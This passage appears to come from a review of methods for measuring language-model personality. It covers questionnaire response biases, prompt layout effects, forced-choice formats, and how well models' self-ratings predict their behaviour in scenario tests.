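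A pull towards the middle fits these gaps better. The six models' average questionnaire scores lie between 42 and 68 on all eight traits, while their TRAIT averages range from about 10 to 88. On seven of the traits, the questionnaire average is closer to 50 than the TRAIT average is. A model that keeps answering "neither agree nor disagree" gets exactly 50, and averaging ratings keeps a mild preference near 50, while counting choices can turn it into an extreme score. Lee and colleagues also used yes/no statements, which have no middle option. For the Dark Triad, these gave scores much closer to TRAIT's than to the questionnaire's, so much of the difference in level on these traits probably comes from how answers are converted to scores. But a uniform pull towards the middle would not change the order of the models, so it can't explain disagreements about rank.

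### Prompt wording and option order

By 2023 researchers had evidence that a questionnaire's layout could matter as much as its content. Gupta, Song and Anumanchipalli (2023), in *Self-Assessment Tests are Unreliable Measures of LLM Personality*, gave a 300-statement Big Five questionnaire to ChatGPT and three sizes of Llama 2's chat version. They used three prompts from earlier studies, each with the answer scale in its original and reversed directions. The table shows ChatGPT's average over the five traits, on the 1–5 scale.

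| Prompt | Original direction | Reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Options labelled with letters | 4.28 | 4.01 |
| Options labelled with numbers | 3.22 | 3.62 |
| A number from 1 to 5, with no list of options | 2.55 | 3.50 |

ChatGPT's extraversion score ranged from 2.47 to 4.57 across the six versions. Within any one version, its scores for the five traits differed by at most 0.85. The scores therefore varied more with the layout than with the trait, as would happen if the model tended to choose answers from one part of the scale.

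The researchers ran 30 significance tests for each model, comparing scores between prompts and between scale directions. The differences were significant in 29 tests for ChatGPT, 19 for Llama 2 70B, 26 for Llama 2 13B and 24 for Llama 2 7B. The researchers recommend against using such questionnaires to measure the personality of language models.

ChatGPT's results for the prompt without an option list may overstate the effect of reversing the scale. Its two averages, 2.55 and 3.50, are almost equally far from the midpoint of 3, on opposite sides, and the same holds for each trait separately. This is what would happen if ChatGPT had given answers with nearly the same meaning both times and the researchers had not converted the ratings to a common direction. This doesn't explain the results for the Llama 2 models or the other two prompts.

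*The Unsampled Truth* (2026), which covers 13 tuned models from four open families, reports that in later models, features of the prompt still account for a substantial share of the explained variation in many settings. The effect was present in models with 14 billion parameters. Scenario answers also change with option order, though in Lee and colleagues' tests they changed about half as often as ratings did. Layout effects in either format can therefore lower the correlation between the two, though the questionnaire probably contributes more.

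### Making a model choose between statements

Socially desirable responding, unlike agreement bias, depends on the content of the statement. A model with this bias agrees that it respects others and denies that it gets back at people, so including statements that run against the trait doesn't correct for it. Psychologists instead have respondents choose between statements that look equally good.

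*Decoding LLM Personality Measurement* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2025) compared ratings with rankings in six models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3. The models rated 120 Big Five statements from 1 to 7 for similarity to their "nature as an AI language model". They also ranked the same statements in groups of three. Each group covered three different traits, and its statements differed by no more than two points on a ten-point desirability scale. The statement ranked most similar earned 1 point and the least similar −1, with the signs reversed for statements that describe the opposite of the trait.

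Ratings and forced-choice rankings both gave high scores for conscientiousness and agreeableness, middling scores for openness, and low scores for neuroticism and extraversion, though extraversion was much lower in the rankings. GPT-3.5-turbo differed from the other models in its ratings but was similar to them in its rankings. The researchers conclude that forced choice captures differences between models better and is less sensitive to temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is. But they varied the temperature only for the forced-choice test, so the experiment can't show which format is less sensitive to it.

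A model that ranks the conscientious statement first has to rank the other two lower, even if all three describe it well. The resulting scores, which psychologists call ipsative, show the order of traits within one model but don't support comparisons of one trait between models.

The study's consistency figures seem to favour forced choice, at .78 to .93, over ratings, at .33 to .85. But the two figures measure different things. For rankings, the index is the share of presentations in which two statements come out in their more common order, over six arrangements of the group. It can't fall below .50, and random ranking would give about .66 on average. For ratings, it compares a model's average score on statements that run with a trait to its average on those that run against it:

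index = 1 − gap / 7.

A model that rated at random would have almost no gap and an index close to 1, so the index is better at detecting a habit of agreeing or disagreeing than at measuring reliability. The index values correspond to a gap of 4.7 points, out of a possible 6, for Llama-3.1-8B and 1.0 to 2.3 points for the other five models. Shifting every rating by one point produces a gap of two, so if the gaps come only from such a habit, it moves the typical rating in those five models by between half a point and just over one point.

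Models may habitually reject statements, since the prompt reminds them that they are AIs. The questionnaire has 18 statements that count toward extraversion and 6 that count against it, compared with 7 and 17 for agreeableness. A model that marked every statement 2 ("very dissimilar") would score 4.8 for agreeableness, 4.2 for conscientiousness, 4.0 for openness, 3.2 for neuroticism and 3.0 for extraversion. This is close to the pattern that Li, Shi and colleagues found. However, they found much the same pattern when models had to rank three statements, which prevents a model from rejecting all three. Rejecting statements may therefore have affected the ratings without being the only source of the profile.

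Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, ran a more controlled comparison. They asked GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to rate how desirable each of 98 Big Five statements would be in an adult. As a check, the models also rated 100 personality adjectives, and their ratings correlated at .95 with people's. An optimisation program then picked 30 pairs of statements that measure different traits but are about equally desirable. For example, it paired "Get chores done right away" with "Make friends easily", which both have a desirability of 8.07 out of 9. The largest difference within any pair is 0.18.

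Nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic answered as 50 invented people. The researchers gave each person a target score on every trait and described the person with adjectives, for example in a line beginning "You are very". For each person, every model rated the 60 statements one by one and judged the 30 pairs on a seven-point scale between the left statement and the right one. It did both tasks twice, once after being told to be honest and once after being told to present itself "in the best possible light".

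The researchers estimated trait scores with item response theory, a family of statistical models that work out a respondent's trait level from the answers and from how strongly each item reflects the trait. This avoids the problem with counting ranks. For each trait they then calculated

d = average change from honest to best light / standard deviation of the changes,

and reversed the sign for neuroticism, so that a positive value always means a change in the desirable direction. If the instruction raises agreeableness by 0.6 on average across the 50 people, and the changes have a standard deviation of 0.3, d is 2. Because of the division, d can be large for a small change if nearly everyone changes by the same amount.

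With ratings, d was positive for all five traits in all nine models, and most models' averages were above 0.5. The researchers advise against using the scores when d is 0.5 or higher. They describe the changes as similar in size to those seen in people told to fake a good impression. With matched pairs, d was smaller for every model, usually below 0.5 and sometimes below 0.2, although some models still changed noticeably.

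The reduction would mean little if the pairs no longer measured personality, so Okada and colleagues correlated the honest scores with the target scores. Scores from the ratings often correlated more strongly with the targets, but for most models, scores from the pairs still correlated at .50 or higher, which the researchers count as acceptable (they call .70 strong). The comparison slightly favors the ratings, because each model gave 60 ratings but only 30 judgments on pairs.

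This is good evidence that a rating scale lets a model make itself look better and that matched pairs make this harder. It doesn't show how much models do this when nobody asks them to. The honest condition also used assigned characters, so the correlations with the targets reflect how well models play a role more than models' default scores.

Socially desirable responding also predicts the wrong direction for several of the gaps between questionnaires and TRAIT. If it mainly affected ratings, models would rate themselves lower on the Dark Triad than their scenario choices suggest, and higher on conscientiousness and agreeableness. In the comparison by Lee and colleagues, they do the opposite on average. The explanation could still hold if social desirability affects scenario choices even more than ratings, which is possible because harmful suggestions are easy to recognise in TRAIT. It fits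 the STAR results better, since models there rate themselves low on impulsiveness but often give impulsive advice.

### A general tendency and a particular situation

Scenario tests and questionnaires could disagree even if neither were distorted, because a scenario adds a situation, a role and competing considerations to a general statement. A model can agree strongly with "Make plans and stick to them" and still advise a user to give up a planned day of study when a friend is taken to hospital.

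If content is the main cause of the disagreement, replacing choices with ratings in the same scenarios should change little. *Emotional Labor Strategy Preferences in LLM Personas* (2026) includes a test of this. GPT-5.4 played 50 characters in 500 scenarios that called for emotional labour, the effort of managing the feelings one shows to others. In one run it chose one of three strategies, and in the other it rated from 1 to 5 how likely it was to use each. Conscientiousness and emotional stability had the strongest correlations with the strategies in both runs, and every significant correlation kept its sign. For example, more conscientious characters were less likely to express their real feelings (r = −.52 in the ratings).

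The answer format therefore made little difference to these correlations, which suggests that forcing a choice is not in itself what sets scenario tests apart. But the evidence comes from one model playing assigned characters, and strong instructions can produce similar patterns in almost any format. The model also rated possible actions rather than general statements about itself, and most of the distortion in the earlier studies arises with such general statements.

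Different content can't be the whole explanation either. Many of the situations that Ai and colleagues used almost repeated the matching questionnaire statement, yet four of the five models they tested gave only weakly related answers to the two. In humans, scenario tests and questionnaires usually correlate at about .5, which gives a rough idea of how much disagreement different content causes even in respondents with stable personalities.

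The correlation across models may be low simply because the questionnaire barely separates the models. Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Personality Without Persons* with 244 models from 49 families, many more than in any of the paired studies. They first assessed whether the items of five Big Five questionnaires were suitable for describing language models. The original items were not suitable enough, but items adapted for language models could be. They then gave the best questionnaire to all 244 models.

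Differences between models accounted for only 3% of the variation in scores. If the other 97% were all random error, the questionnaire's reliability for comparing models would be .03, and its correlation with even a perfect scenario test could not exceed √.03, or about .17. This is the worst case, because some of the 97% may come from patterns that all models share, such as higher ratings for agreeableness than for neuroticism, which don't affect how the models rank. Averaging over many statements would also make a model's score more reliable than a single answer.

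Zierahn and colleagues also found that four of the five traits were almost indistinguishable, with correlations of at least .92. Two scores that correlate at .92 share about 85% of their variation, so a model's score on one of these traits nearly determines its scores on the other three. A scenario test that separates the traits can't agree with such a questionnaire on every trait. TRAIT, for example, tends to give high scores for conscientiousness and low scores for extraversion, and alignment tuning moves the two in opposite directions.

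Their comparisons of base models with tuned versions suggest that alignment tuning moves Big Five scores towards socially desirable traits. A shared tendency to give desirable answers would explain much of the collapse, because it would raise or lower several traits together. A questionnaire that mostly measures how favourably a model describes itself is a distorted test of the Big Five, and it also measures something different from a scenario test, so distortion and different content are hard to separate.

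### When self-ratings predict behaviour

The separation explanation attributes the disagreement to the models themselves. The strongest evidence on this comes from Kocielnik and colleagues, who found that task-specific statements predicted behaviour far better than Big Five ratings did. The table compares how strongly those statements correlated with behaviour within one conversation and across separate ones. The last column comes from a further test in which they varied the model's assigned character between runs.

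| Task | Same conversation | Separate conversations | Separate conversations, assigned characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty about its own confidence | .67 | .53 | .38 |
| Going along with someone else's opinion on a moral dilemma | .47 | −.07 | .09 |
| Risk-taking in a card game | .22 | .12 | No clear change |
| Hidden bias | −.59 | −.66 | −.63 |

In the same conversation, the average correlation for the three tasks other than hidden bias was within the range for people, about .25 to .50. If self-description and conduct were completely separate in language models, these correlations should have been close to zero.

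Much of the link depends on the model seeing its own ratings, though. The task-specific statements described a policy, such as flipping cards carefully, and Kocielnik and colleagues found that models tended to adopt a policy after being asked to evaluate it. When the ratings and tasks were in separate conversations, only two of the 11 models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B, kept a significantly positive average across the tasks. Qwen3-235B's average fell from .72 to −.14.

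The correlation on the moral dilemmas was lost because the models' behaviour was unstable, not because of their self-ratings. The self-ratings agreed fairly well between the two set-ups, with a correlation of .59. The behaviour did not (−.02), and in some models it reversed almost completely. No self-rating can predict behaviour that changes this much with the earlier conversation. A model that reports on itself honestly but behaves inconsistently would produce the same correlations as one that misdescribes itself.

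The negative correlation for hidden bias may be partly a product of the scoring. The statements came in two versions, one supporting unbiased judgments and the other quick, intuitive ones. The researchers changed the sign of the behaviour score to match, so that a positive correlation would mean that the model had followed the policy it endorsed. A model that shows the same bias in every run and always endorses the unbiased policy more strongly would therefore get a strongly negative correlation, even in separate conversations. Such a model fails to act on its stated intention, but it doesn't become more biased as its intention to avoid bias grows.

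The Big Five ratings predicted behaviour very poorly in the same tests. Of 88 correlations with behaviour, three were significant, and only one of those was in the expected direction. If the true correlations had all been .20, roughly the upper limit for broad traits in people, about 27 of the 88 should have been significant with 54 runs per correlation. The breadth of the traits alone therefore doesn't explain the result.

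The study design may account for some of the disagreement. Runs of the same model differed in randomness settings and general instructions, which are unlikely to change its personality noticeably. If a model's agreeableness barely varies between runs, its correlation with behaviour will tend to be weak. The task-specific statements had an advantage because they came in two opposing versions, so their ratings could vary with the version. The gap between the two kinds of statement in these data therefore reflects this difference in design as well as the difference between broad and narrow questions.

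A correlation across runs of one model also doesn't show whether self-ratings rank different models correctly. Kocielnik and colleagues write in an appendix that differences between models' self-reports do correspond to differences in their behaviour, which makes self-reports useful for choosing a model, but they give no coefficient. If they are right, a questionnaire could help to rank models even if it doesn't predict how one model's behaviour varies from run to run, provided that its statements are about the behaviour in question.
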